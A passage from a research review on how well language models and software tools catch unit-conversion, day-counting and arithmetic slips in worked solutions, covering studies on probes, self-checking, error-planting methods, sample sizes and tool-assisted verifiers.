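| Wrong formula | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 23 |
| Unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign or direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Calculation | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 | 87 |
| No error after all | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Answers read | 19 | 39 | 39 | 40 | 137 |

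Only one of the 411 individual readings named a unit error. Calculation errors can't have hidden unit errors, because units came earlier in the list. The experts probably didn't overlook them either, because they came from a group of 15 who had reviewed the templates beforehand and had each rejected one with a planted conversion error, such as multiplying by 100 to turn kilopascals into pascals.

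However, the scoring may have hidden some unit slips. The experts read only answers that an automatic check had marked wrong, and that check accepts answers that are off by a factor of 60, 100, 1,000 or 3,600, whatever unit the model wrote. The rule is there because a model may reasonably answer in kilonewtons when the answer key is in newtons, but it also accepts 120 hours in place of 2 hours. Confusing US and imperial gallons would still count as wrong, because a factor of 1.2 isn't on the list.

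Gull and colleagues also rescored the answers with a stricter rule that allowed a factor only if the written unit justified it. They changed several other rules at the same time, and no model's score moved by more than 0.8 percentage points. Hidden unit slips are therefore unlikely to account for much of the 19% of available points that gpt-oss-20b had lost, but they could account for a substantial part of the 1.3% that Claude Sonnet 5 had lost.

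Models make more arithmetic slips than their wrong answers alone suggest. A program rechecked the arithmetic that models had written out and found at least one false result in 0.6% to 23% of their correct answers, depending on the model. An expert reviewed 189 of these cases and confirmed 171 as real slips. This check would miss a wrong conversion factor followed by correct arithmetic, so there is no matching figure for unit slips.

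### A model that left conversions out

In other problems, one model made unit slips far more often than arithmetic slips. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, took 1,000 short problems and restated the quantities in a smaller unit, but still asked for the answer in the original unit. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the total length must be given in metres.

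Mistral Small 4 solved 98% of these problems in their original form but only 70% when they were restated. The other four systems, three versions of small Qwen models and gpt-oss-20b, solved at least 97% of the restated problems. Of Mistral's 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. In the problem about the boards, it correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres, then gave the answer as 3,630 metres.

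This is an omitted conversion, but the errors of a factor of 10 are harder to explain that way. Omitting a conversion from centimetres to metres gives an error of a factor of 100, and from millilitres to litres a factor of 1,000, so in some of the factor-of-10 errors the model may have attempted the conversion and got it wrong.

Nearly all the power-of-ten errors came from two of the four types of problem. Mistral got 44% right when multiplying a length by a number of items and 61% right when finding a fraction of a container's capacity, but 94% right when subtracting distances and 98% right when adding volumes. The model could evidently convert units, but often didn't in the first two types.

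Mistral also wrote much shorter replies to the restated problems. Half were no longer than 11 tokens, while the typical length for each of the other systems was between 53 and 205. Writing out the working may have made those systems less likely to skip the conversion, though they differ from Mistral in many other ways.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. The answer check in *EngTrace* accepts answers that are off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, so it would have marked 169 of Mistral's 265 power-of-ten errors as correct. Atta-Duncan also put a conversion into every restated problem, which gave the model many more chances to leave one out. The 70% figure describes one model on a few kinds of problem, and *EngTrace* probably understates how often models make unit slips. Neither study measured how often models miscount days.

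Unit conversion was a much more general weakness in the first years of ChatGPT. In *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT got 48% of conversion problems in English right, or 77% when prompted to think step by step. Most errors involved the size of one unit relative to another, such as the number of centimetres in a decimetre. But adding the relevant conversion facts to a prompt with worked examples didn't help, so even then, missing facts were not the only cause. ChatGPT scored 80% with the examples alone and 76% with the facts added.

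### Reading errors from a model's internal state

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, such as flawed and correct solutions, without changing the model. If the scores separate the two groups, the layer contains information that distinguishes them, though the model may not use that information.

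Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested probes on 1,400 solutions to 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They left 500 solutions correct and planted an error in each of the other 900, within what looked like the model's own earlier answer. The five kinds of error were adding 1 to a result, using the wrong operation, giving the wrong unit (such as hours instead of minutes), multiplying a result by 10, and confusing a percentage with its remainder (such as 30% with 70%). Later steps followed from the wrong value.

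The experiments used four small models, one of them both with and without reasoning. The table shows how well a probe did at three tasks. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a random flawed case above a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the two middle columns, the probe's training data contained no errors of the kind being tested.

| Model | Any planted error | Result out by 1, unseen in training | Wrong unit, unseen in training | Whether the error spoils the final answer |
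|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.916 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.992 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.961 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.920 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.920 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The probes separated flawed solutions from correct ones almost perfectly, and wrong units were easier to detect than results that were off by 1. In this experiment, a result off by 1 is a small arithmetic slip rather than a miscount of days, because the solution contains a false sum.

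Almost none of this showed in what the models wrote. Without reasoning, they expressed no doubt in any of the 258 cases for each model, and with reasoning, Qwen3-4B expressed doubt in only 1–2%. When the prompt asked for a confidence score, the models gave scores near the top or bottom of the scale, and they were wrong about equally often at both ends. Measures based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words were little better at detecting errors, scoring at most 0.69.

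The last column shows that the probes couldn't predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer. If a probe gives nearly every flawed solution a high score, its scores can't do much to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. But the test was also weak, because the models solved only 13–31% of the problems even when the earlier steps were correct, so in most cases the final answer would have been wrong without the error.

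Reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on flawed solutions from 28% to 1%. But its replies averaged only about 90 tokens, very short for a model that reasons before answering, so this result is a poor guide to how reasoning usually affects such errors.

### Whether the probe detects an error or an unusual number

The planted errors also changed the wording of the solutions. If the correct solutions to a problem say "minutes" and the flawed ones say "hours", a probe can learn to detect the word "hours", whether or not the model has registered a mistake. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two checks. In one, they tested the probes only on problems not used in training, and the scores changed by at most 0.003. In the other, which produced the middle columns of the table, they left one kind of error out of the training and tested on that kind alone.

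These checks show that the probes hadn't simply memorised particular problems or words, but they don't rule out more general clues. The program that generated the problems drew its numbers from fixed lists, so correct results may tend to be rounder or more familiar than wrong ones. For example, adding 1 to a correct result of 40 gives a less typical number, and so does multiplying where the problem calls for adding.

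Some of the researchers' own measurements support this objection. A probe applied to an average over the whole text scored about 0.91 before the first layer, using only the words and digits present. A probe applied to only the last token scored 0.5 at that point, because the last token carries no information about earlier text until a layer brings it in. After one layer, its score was already about 0.9. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' models, the correct sum became readable only in much later layers, so a signal this early is unlikely to come from redoing the arithmetic. The rise from 0.9 to 0.99 in later layers could still reflect some checking.

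*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* studies mistakes that a model made itself. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, added pairs of three-digit numbers, and probes read its internal state at the equals sign, before it had written an answer. The probes therefore could not have been detecting a wrong number in the text. They predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the first digit of the answer would be right, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 80–90% when the sums were part of a worked solution.

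The probes could also read the correct first digit from the model's state about as well as the digit the model was going to write. They found the correct digit only in the later layers, although the two numbers to be added were readable by the fifth. The probes were therefore probably not doing the addition themselves, since they should then have found the answer in the early layers too. The researchers think the model holds partial information about the correct result and sometimes fails to turn it into the right output.

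A probe that had to place the ten digits along a straight line did poorly, while one that arranged them in a circle, like the numbers on a clock, did well. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong formula for it.

This is better evidence that a model can register its own arithmetic slips than the planted errors are. But it covers only simple sums, not wrong conversion factors or miscounted days, which may be harder to detect this way. A model that miscalculates 46 × 2.5 may still have the correct answer, 115, partly present in its state, while one that takes a US gallon to be 4.546 litres may have no trace of the correct figure, 3.785, for a probe to find.

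### Chance slips and false beliefs

A model that makes a chance slip, such as writing 46 × 2.5 = 105, may well write 115 on the next attempt. A model that always uses the same wrong size for the gallon will convert 115 gallons to 523 litres every time. Asking again exposes only the chance slip, because the answers disagree.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for questions on trivia and school science. For each wrong answer, they asked the model the same question 15 more times, and they counted the error as consistent if all the replies meant the same as the original answer. The table compares how well four methods separated wrong answers from right ones, on the same scale as before. Each range covers four models and both sets of questions.

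| Method | Errors that varied | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probing the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Adding a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Comparing repeated answers could not catch the consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for not varying. The other rows are more informative. Models were worse at judging their own consistent errors, and even their internal states contained weaker signs of them. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. So false beliefs may account for a growing share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

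The engineering results partly support the view that arithmetic slips happen by chance while unit slips are systematic. *EngTrace* generated 15 problems with different numbers from each of its 150 templates, and no model failed all 15 for more than five templates. Most wrong answers therefore came from methods that the model could carry out on other occasions, which suggests chance slips.

But the match is only approximate. Gemma 2 2B often failed to correct its own sums, even with a warning in the prompt that a step looked suspicious. Mistral's omitted conversions don't fit either category, because the model had the fact and applied it correctly in some kinds of problem but regularly left the conversion out in others. Similarly, GPT-6 Luna, when used as a checker, accepted worksheets that lacked a correction it applied in its own solutions. A miscount of days could have any of these causes.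 A model might lose track of the count once, always leave out the starting date, or include that date only in some problems.

### When a second look by the same model helps

Redoing a step works if the model is likely to get it right the second time. Goel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on 65 flawed solutions. When they only added an instruction to recheck the work, no final answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They also had the model write the previous step again from scratch. For wrong units, this corrected seven of 16 final answers and made one right answer wrong. For results out by 1, it corrected four of 13 and made five right answers wrong.

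The model hadn't made those errors itself, so there was no particular reason to expect it to repeat them. Gemma's own addition errors were harder to correct. The probe correctly flagged 178 wrong steps, but even the best wording of the prompt to redo them fixed only 21. The probe also flagged 22 correct steps by mistake, and most wordings left all of them unchanged. When the model retried a wrong step, its earlier result was still in the text, which may have made it more likely to give the same answer.

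Models may also be more tolerant of their own mistakes than of other models'. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. Each model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written the answer itself, after allowing for how lenient the judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. Models would show this pattern if their mistakes came from false beliefs that they still held when checking.

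A second look can still help if it adds something the first attempt lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system in which a model checks work by copies of itself, lists several ways. Comparing several attempts shows where they disagree, which helps with random slips. Looking up a disputed fact can correct a false belief, since a reference table gives the size of a US gallon regardless of the model's answer. A checklist written by people can prompt the model to look for a step that every attempt left out.

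A second model can also help, provided it doesn't share the mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer to only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Those questions were about trivia and science, however, and models may agree more often on a common miscount, as in Ruddell's example.

Asking the same question in different units was a poor check. Atta-Duncan gave all five systems 120 problems in three forms, such as decimals, fractions and smaller units, and looked for disagreements between the answers. In 121 of the 122 disagreements, the answer chosen from the three was correct, so the disagreement was a false alarm. There was little to find because the systems made almost no errors on the original problems, and each restatement gave them another chance to slip. Rewording the problems without changing their numbers or units produced only 15 disagreements.

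Models also don't always correct the errors they find. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked their work in more than 99% of cases, and when a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But the checks missed many errors, and the agents fixed only about half of those they found.

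## Whether the way errors are planted explains the disagreement

The main studies behind the three views disagree. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 missed arithmetic slips most often, while Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal consider unit errors more insidious. Nusrat found that some weaker models caught nearly every unit slip but missed omitted factors. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the GPT-4 result directly, because most of the checkers in that study did best on calculation errors.

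But the four studies mostly measured different things, and their errors differ in ways that could have changed the results.

| | Li and colleagues | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Nusrat | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge a solution | Finish a solution | Judge a worksheet or a result | Find every wrong section of a long solution |
| Meaning of "unit error" | Wrong conversion factor | True value restated in another unit | Value used in the wrong unit | Any wrong use or conversion of units |
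| Size of errors | Not controlled | Arithmetic not controlled; unit changes keep the quantity the same | 85% move the result by 5% or more | Not controlled |
| Who wrote the errors | GPT-4 | A program (arithmetic), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (units) | A program | The models that wrote the solutions |
| Correct work included | In a smaller test only | Unaltered openings, as a baseline | 150 calculations | Correct sections of the same solutions |
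| Models tested | From 2023 | From Ministral 3B to GPT 5.2 | From Gemma 3 27B to GPT-6 Astra | From 2024 and early 2025 |

As the task row shows, one study asked models to finish solutions rather than find errors, so its results can't contradict the catch rates from the other three.

### What each study calls a unit error

He et al. collected 1,236 long solutions by three reasoning models, and human annotators marked the errors. The researchers sorted these into 23 types under eight headings. They counted unit errors as calculation errors, along with wrong sums, misused formulas and mishandled variables, but counted a misremembered constant as a knowledge error. Li et al. grouped unit-conversion errors with wrong operators and wrong formulas as "common sense" errors. The pump's 115 × 4.546 = 523 could be classed as a calculation, knowledge or "common sense" error.

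How a study groups errors into types can change its results. GPT-4 caught 68% of Li and colleagues' calculation errors, but 99% of their unit errors and more than 99% of their formula errors. If these three types were counted as one, as in the other study, the combined catch rate would be about 89%. That is still lower than the rate for any of the remaining types, the lowest of which is 93%, so the grouping explains only part of the contrast.

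The rest of the disagreement may come from what the calculation errors were compared with. He and colleagues compared the five most common types of error, and most checkers did worst on strategy errors, where a solution takes an unsuitable approach. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors, on a measure that combines how many wrong sections a checker finds with how often the sections it flags are wrong. A wrong sum may be easier to find than a bad strategy but harder to find than a unit error, such as treating an hour as 50 minutes. The study gives no separate result for unit errors.

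Another mismatch is that Li and colleagues class omitted conversions as "missing step" errors, together with deleted steps that have nothing to do with units. In one of their examples, the solution adds 2 hours to two periods of 24 minutes and gets 50. GPT-4 caught 99% of unit errors, but because of this classification, that figure covers only wrong conversion factors. GPT-4 also caught 94% of missing steps, but nobody has reported how many of those were conversions.

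### Who wrote the errors and how large they were

Large errors are often easier to catch, so comparing 60-fold unit slips with 2% miscounts of days could mostly measure the effect of error size.

Li and colleagues' example of a calculation error was smaller than their examples of unit and counting errors. But their prompt for planting calculation errors also included 48 ÷ 2 = 12, which is half the correct value, so not all of those errors were small. Without the size of every error, there is no way to tell how much of GPT-4's gap comes from error size.

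Nusrat planted only errors large enough to move the result outside the tolerance. That rule would allow a day missing from the pump's 46 but not one missing from a year. It would also exclude some real mistakes in medical physics. Leaving out either of two corrections to a radiation reading breaks the calibration protocol, but in the hardest calibration problems doing so never moved the answer outside the tolerance.

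Which model writes the errors also matters. GPT-4's gap between unit and calculation errors fell by about half when GLM-4 wrote them. This is the most direct evidence that the way errors are planted explains part of the disagreement, though GLM-4's set had only 100 errors of each kind. GLM-4 probably wrote more obvious calculation errors, since its own catch rate for them also rose, from 47% to 61%. That rate should have fallen if models were blind to their own errors. Neither model's catch rate for unit errors changed by more than about a point, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get a familiar conversion factor subtly wrong.

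Models' difficulty in catching their own errors can still distort other tests. In a test by He and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when checking its own solutions than when checking those of other models. In Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the changed units and was also one of the 13 models tested on them.

### Errors that can't be seen, and errors that give themselves away

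A planted error is a fair test only if the checker has some way of finding it. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) took figures from the annual filings of 43 large US companies and made flawed versions by changing one number in each. In 119 of the 1,942 flawed versions, the changed number did not appear in the statements that a checker would see, so Panda left them out of the scoring. Three of them were among the 65 flawed statements chosen for testing language models. If those three had been scored, even a perfect checker could have caught only 95% of the 65.

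A wrong conversion factor isn't hidden in this way, because the factor itself is on the page.

The next table covers two of Panda's four kinds of error. An arithmetic error changes a number so that a list no longer adds up to its total. A magnitude error changes a single figure by a chosen percentage, from under 1% to over 20%.

| Model | Arithmetic errors caught | Magnitude errors caught | Correct statements rejected |
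|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16/16 | 7/7 | 0/43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4/16 | 4/7 | 9/43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7/16 | 4/7 | 22/43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12/16 | 7/7 | 32/43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14/16 | 7/7 | 36/43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16/16 | 7/7 | 41/43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16/16 | 7/7 | 41/43 |
| Seven others, each | 16/16 | 7/7 | 43/43 |

Ten of the 14 models caught every arithmetic error, but nine of those ten also rejected at least 95% of the correct statements. The four models with intermediate results, from Gemma to Llama 4 Scout, rejected statements with arithmetic errors about as often as correct ones (Youden's J between −0.07 and 0.04). They did somewhat better on magnitude errors, but there were only seven of those, so the difference means little.

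The statements left out some of the lines that make up each total, so even correct ones often didn't add up. These results therefore don't show that the models were bad at adding. Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory come to $18.2 billion, while its total current assets are $35.0 billion, because the statement omits the other current assets. GPT-4.1 did this sum correctly and reported an error. Of its 41 false alarms, 39 pointed to real gaps like this one. Panda's prompt also listed simplified sums to check, which probably encouraged these false alarms. To judge whether a statement in this test contains an "arithmetic error", a checker has to allow for lines it can't see, so the task is more like finding Nusrat's omitted factors than checking 46 × 2.5 = 105.

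Stronger models didn't reliably do better. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected none of the 43 correct statements, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all of them.

Other planted errors are too easy to see. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted numbers to match the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79% of all the errors instead of 100%. Qwen3 fell from 94% to 84%, and Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 66%.

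Some of Li and colleagues' unit errors could also be spotted because they contradicted another step. Their rules allowed only one wrong step, so in their example, 2 hours becomes 2 × 50 = 100 minutes, but a later step correctly turns 0.4 hours into 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes. A checker could notice that the two steps disagree without knowing how many minutes are in an hour. The corresponding calculation error, 168 ÷ 3 = 55, contradicts nothing else in the solution. Such contradictions may have raised GPT-4's catch rate for unit errors in solutions with more than one conversion.

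Nusrat's 20 flawed worksheets without the inverse-square correction also lacked the step that calculates it, so a checker familiar with the calculation could have noticed that a step was missing. The weaker models still accepted most of these worksheets, which makes their failure more striking.

Seven of Nusrat's flawed results had the opposite problem. Some gave the machine output for a whole course of treatment instead of a single session. With no working shown and a prompt that didn't restate what the number was meant to be, such a result was the right answer to a different question. Most of the wrong results that the five best checkers accepted were among these seven.

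### How many errors a comparison needs

Nusrat tested most of the models on only 14 unit slips in the worksheets. If a model misses a share *m* of all unit slips, its chance of catching 14 in a row is (1 − *m*)¹⁴. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 19%, so a model with a perfect score could still have a true miss rate of up to about 19% (one-sided 95% bound). A model that misses 15% of unit slips would catch all 14 about one time in ten.

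The same calculation gives an upper limit of 8% for a model that caught all 34 arithmetic slips and 7% for one that caught all 44 omitted factors. The limit is 35% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were tested on only seven unit slips and caught them all. So perfect scores in every column don't show that the kinds of error are equally easy to catch.

Adding models doesn't solve this problem. Together, the 12 models caught unit slips 151 times out of 154, but they were all tested on the same 14 errors. If those 14 happened to be easy, all the scores would be too high.

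Suppose that checkers really catch 95% of one kind of slip and 85% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs this many cases of each kind:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15))² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 140

The 0.90 is the average of the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a 95% catch rate from a 90% one would take about 435 cases of each kind.

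By this standard, Li and colleagues planted enough errors, with 200 of each kind. GPT-4's gap was far wider than 10 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Nusrat's 14 unit slips were far too few to compare with the 34 arithmetic slips. Measuring a false-alarm rate also takes a large sample. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected none of Panda's 43 correct statements, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8%.

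### An experiment that would separate the views

A better test would plant different kinds of slip at the same step of the same solution, each producing the same wrong number. The pump problem shows that this is possible. In the last row, the problem includes the hose that leaks 3% of the water.

| Kind of slip | Flawed line | Arithmetic slip with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conversion | 115 × 4.546 = 523 | 115 × 3.785 = 523 |
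| Miscounted days | 28 + 17 = 45 | 29 + 17 = 45 |
| Omitted factor | 115 × 3.785 = 435 | 115 × 3.785 × 0.97 = 435 |

The errors in each row have the same size and position, so neither can explain a difference in catch rates within that row. Li and colleagues found that the position of a calculation error in an eight-step solution made no significant difference, but this may not hold for other kinds of error.

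Half the problems would state the facts the checker needs. They would give the size of a US gallon, the length of March with the counting rule worked out, or the full formula including the factor for the leak. The other half would leave the checker to supply them.

The correct solutions could use the same lines as the flawed ones, with only the problem changed. The line 115 × 4.546 = 523 is right if the pump delivers British gallons, 28 + 17 = 45 is right if the count excludes the first day, and 115 × 3.785 = 435 is right if the hose doesn't leak. Checkers then couldn't rely on an odd number or a missing step to spot the errors. An arithmetic slip is wrong whatever the problem says, so each one would need a correct version of its own sum.

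The checkers should include weak and strong models, and each should judge the solutions both with and without written reasoning. Some of the errors should be small, because if the strong models catch every error, the experiment can't show which kind is harder for them to catch.

The three views predict different results:

| View | Facts not stated | Facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and calendar slips escape | Checkers catch fewer wrong conversions and miscounts than arithmetic slips | The gap mostly closes |
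| Arithmetic slips are harder | Checkers catch fewer arithmetic slips than familiar wrong conversions | The gap remains or widens |
| The missing fact matters | Checkers miss omitted factors but catch wrong conversions about as often as arithmetic slips | Checkers catch more omitted factors |

A fair test of the second view would have to include many familiar conversions, such as minutes to hours. If that view is right, the gap should also be smaller when checkers reason in writing.

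The third view is less clear because its predictions depend on what counts as a "missing fact." If the term covers anything the checker has to remember, and not only a factor left out of the solution, wrong conversions should also be harder to catch than arithmetic slips when the facts aren't stated. The third view would then make nearly the same predictions as the first.

Using the same solutions for each pair reduces the number needed, because a checker that struggles with a problem will tend to miss both versions. In the best case, about 80 solutions could replace the 140 needed for each kind. But the first view also predicts that stating the facts will help more with unit slips than with arithmetic slips, and establishing that takes more cases. Suppose checkers catch 95% of arithmetic slips either way, and catch 95% of unit slips when the factor is stated but 85% when it isn't. The study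 would then need about 210 solutions per group if each of the four groups used separate solutions.

Nusrat plans a test with several named errors, a matching set of correct calculations, and a sample size fixed in advance. The correct worksheets will vary in length and layout, so that checkers can no longer detect an omitted step from those features alone. The plan doesn't mention stating the needed facts in half of the problems, which would show whether checkers miss slips because they fail to recall those facts.

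## What unit libraries and calendar programs catch, and what they leave

If a checker can't reliably remember the size of a US gallon or redo 46 × 2.5, a program can do both. The pump example shows what each kind of program can and can't do.

A calculator automates recomputation, so it catches only the arithmetic slip.

A dimension check compares kinds of quantity, such as volume and time, and ignores the numbers. Multiplying 2.5 gallons per day by 46 days cancels the time and leaves a volume, as the problem requires. A solution that added litres to days would fail. But the check misses a mix-up between US and British gallons, which are both volumes, or between minutes and hours, which are both times. It also misses an inverted conversion factor. The factor of 3.785 litres per gallon is a volume divided by a volume, so dividing a volume by it gives another volume, just as multiplying does.

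A unit library also stores the size of each unit. Given 115 US gallons, it returns 435 litres, which shows that the solution's figure of 523 litres is wrong. If the user enters British gallons by mistake, the library returns 523 litres, and the wrong figure appears correct.

A calendar program uses the right length for March, but subtracting 3 March from 17 April gives 45 days, the same number as the miscount. The program gives 46 only if the user asks it to include both dates.

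| Flaw in the solution | Calculator | Dimension check | Unit library, set to US gallons | Calendar program, set to include both dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 × 2.5 = 105 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 115 × 4.546 = 523 | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| 28 + 17 = 45 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 3% leak left out | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Comparing a summary with its source

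Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested a program that combines several of these checks. The UnitGraph Verifier compares a sentence from a scientific paper with a one-sentence summary of it, without using a language model. It works in this order:

1. It looks for claims such as "highest" or "leads to" that appear only in the summary, and labels a summary with one of these "unsupported".
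2. It extracts every quantity from both sentences as a number and a unit.
3. It normalises the quantities, for example by rewriting M as mol/L and 1.2e-9 as an ordinary decimal.
4. It pairs up the quantities and compares their dimensions. If the source has 12 nM (an amount per volume) and the summary has 12 mg/mL (a mass per volume), the label is "unit error".
5. If the dimensions match, it compares the sizes. A difference of a factor of ten or more is a "scale error".
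6. It looks for reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower", and for values attached to the wrong thing. If it finds neither, it labels the summary "correct".

Step 5 would catch minutes mistaken for hours, an error of a factor of 60. It would accept 523 litres where the source has 435, and 45 days where the source has 46. The program also needs a source that contains the right figure, which the pump problem lacks.

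Zhang tested it on 1,500 summaries written by a language model, most with a deliberate error. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect).

| System | Average over five labels | Unit error | Scale error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, the best ready-made neural checker | 0.295 | 0.337 | 0.000 |
| UnitGraph Verifier | 0.537 | 0.620 | 0.612 |
| Small model trained on this task | 0.899 | 0.923 | 0.896 |
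| GPT-5.5 | 0.951 | 0.975 | 0.958 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.967 |

The program beat all six ready-made neural checkers, but the comparison was unfair to them. These checkers only decide whether a source supports a summary, and Zhang's rule for turning a "no" into one of the error labels could never produce "scale error", so their scores of zero don't show that they overlooked wrong magnitudes. Claude Opus 4.7 had an advantage because it had settled the correct label for the 140 summaries on which two other models disagreed, but both large models did far better than the program.

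More surprisingly, the program accepted only 48% of 181 correct summaries in which Zhang had rewritten quantities in equivalent forms, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C. A unit library converts these exactly, so the errors probably come from extracting the quantities and deciding which ones to compare.

The small trained model scored even lower, at 36.5%. Zhang then used the program's conversion rules to generate extra training examples, and the model's score rose to 98.2%. The rules were more useful for training a model than for checking summaries directly.

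The program correctly judged 54% of 206 scientific claims from an outside collection called SciFact-Open, little better than the 51% it would have scored by accepting every claim. The trained model scored 80%, or 83% with the extra examples. The false claims in that collection aren't built around changed units or magnitudes, so they contain few errors the program could detect.

### A checker with tools

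A language model can read the text and leave the calculation to a program. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to use a Python interpreter and a unit-conversion tool when judging answers to scientific questions. The model receives a question, a proposed answer and the correct answer, and decides whether the two answers match.

The model's accuracy with the tools also depended on how it was trained. After initial training on examples of tool use, it was right in 76.9% of the cases where it called a tool. Reinforcement learning then raised that figure to 90.0%. This second stage rewarded correct verdicts, gave a bonus for reaching them with a tool, and penalised wrong verdicts reached without one.

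| Model | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier with tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| OpenAI's o3, without tools | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| The model it was trained from, without tools | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% |

The small model beat the much larger o3 on all three tests. It also beat the model it was trained from, but that gain came from both the tools and the extra training, so the table doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

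A conversion tool can work correctly and still be given the wrong input. In one published example, the proposed answer was −7.00 kJ/mol and the correct one was 5.48 × 10²² eV per mole. The model left out the minus sign when it entered 7.0 into the tool, got about 4.37 × 10²², and rejected the answer. It was right to reject it, but if the proposed answer had been −8.78 kJ/mol, leaving out the minus sign would have produced a match and the sign error would have been missed.

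CoSineVerifier also can't check a new calculation, because it needs the correct answer. Given 435 litres as the reference for the pump, it would only have to compare 523 and 426 with that number. Its instructions are to ignore errors in the reasoning and to accept a correct number with no unit. That suits its main purposes, grading and training other models, but "435" alone would pass even if the writer had meant gallons.

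### Converting exactly once

When a model and a program can both convert a value, someone has to decide which one does it. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, faced this choice while automating a public collection of experimental limits on dark matter. Papers usually publish these limits as curves, but one paper may plot the strength of a particle's interaction, called its coupling, while another plots the square of the coupling.

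One paper in the test plotted the squared coupling to electrons, so its values needed a square root before going into the repository. Sometimes the language model took the root and the conversion program took it again, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake made correct readings of the graph wrong by a factor of about 100 million. A dimension check would have caught neither, because the coupling and its square are both pure numbers.

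Yuan and Ramanathan fixed this by having the model return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity. A reviewed conversion registry then converts the values once. The typical error for the same paper fell to about 10%.

The model can still convert a value and then label it as unconverted. Before each conversion, the program therefore checks whether the numbers are plausible for the named quantity. The square of a tiny coupling is far smaller than the coupling, so the program can detect when the model has already taken the square root. In one case, this prevented an error of a factor of a million. The check would be too coarse to distinguish US gallons from imperial gallons.

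If the registry has no entry for a quantity, the program flags the paper for human review, as it did for 20 of 329 papers. An earlier version searched the model's description for familiar symbols and sometimes applied the wrong conversion. For example, it treated the product *g*ₛ*g*ₚ as *g*ₚ.

A registry can also contain a wrong factor. In their test, the researchers used the same registry to convert the extracted and reference curves, so a wrong factor applied to both would have left the difference between them unchanged. They had to check the factors separately against the literature.

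Overall, an agent did better than the pipeline with a fixed division of labour. The agent is a model that chooses its own method, writes code and does its own conversions, and Yuan and Ramanathan now use it by default. With Claude Fable 5, 52.6% of the agent's curves succeeded, compared with 20.9% of the fixed pipeline's. A curve succeeded if it covered nearly the same range as the reference and agreed with it within a factor of two at 90% or more of the points compared.

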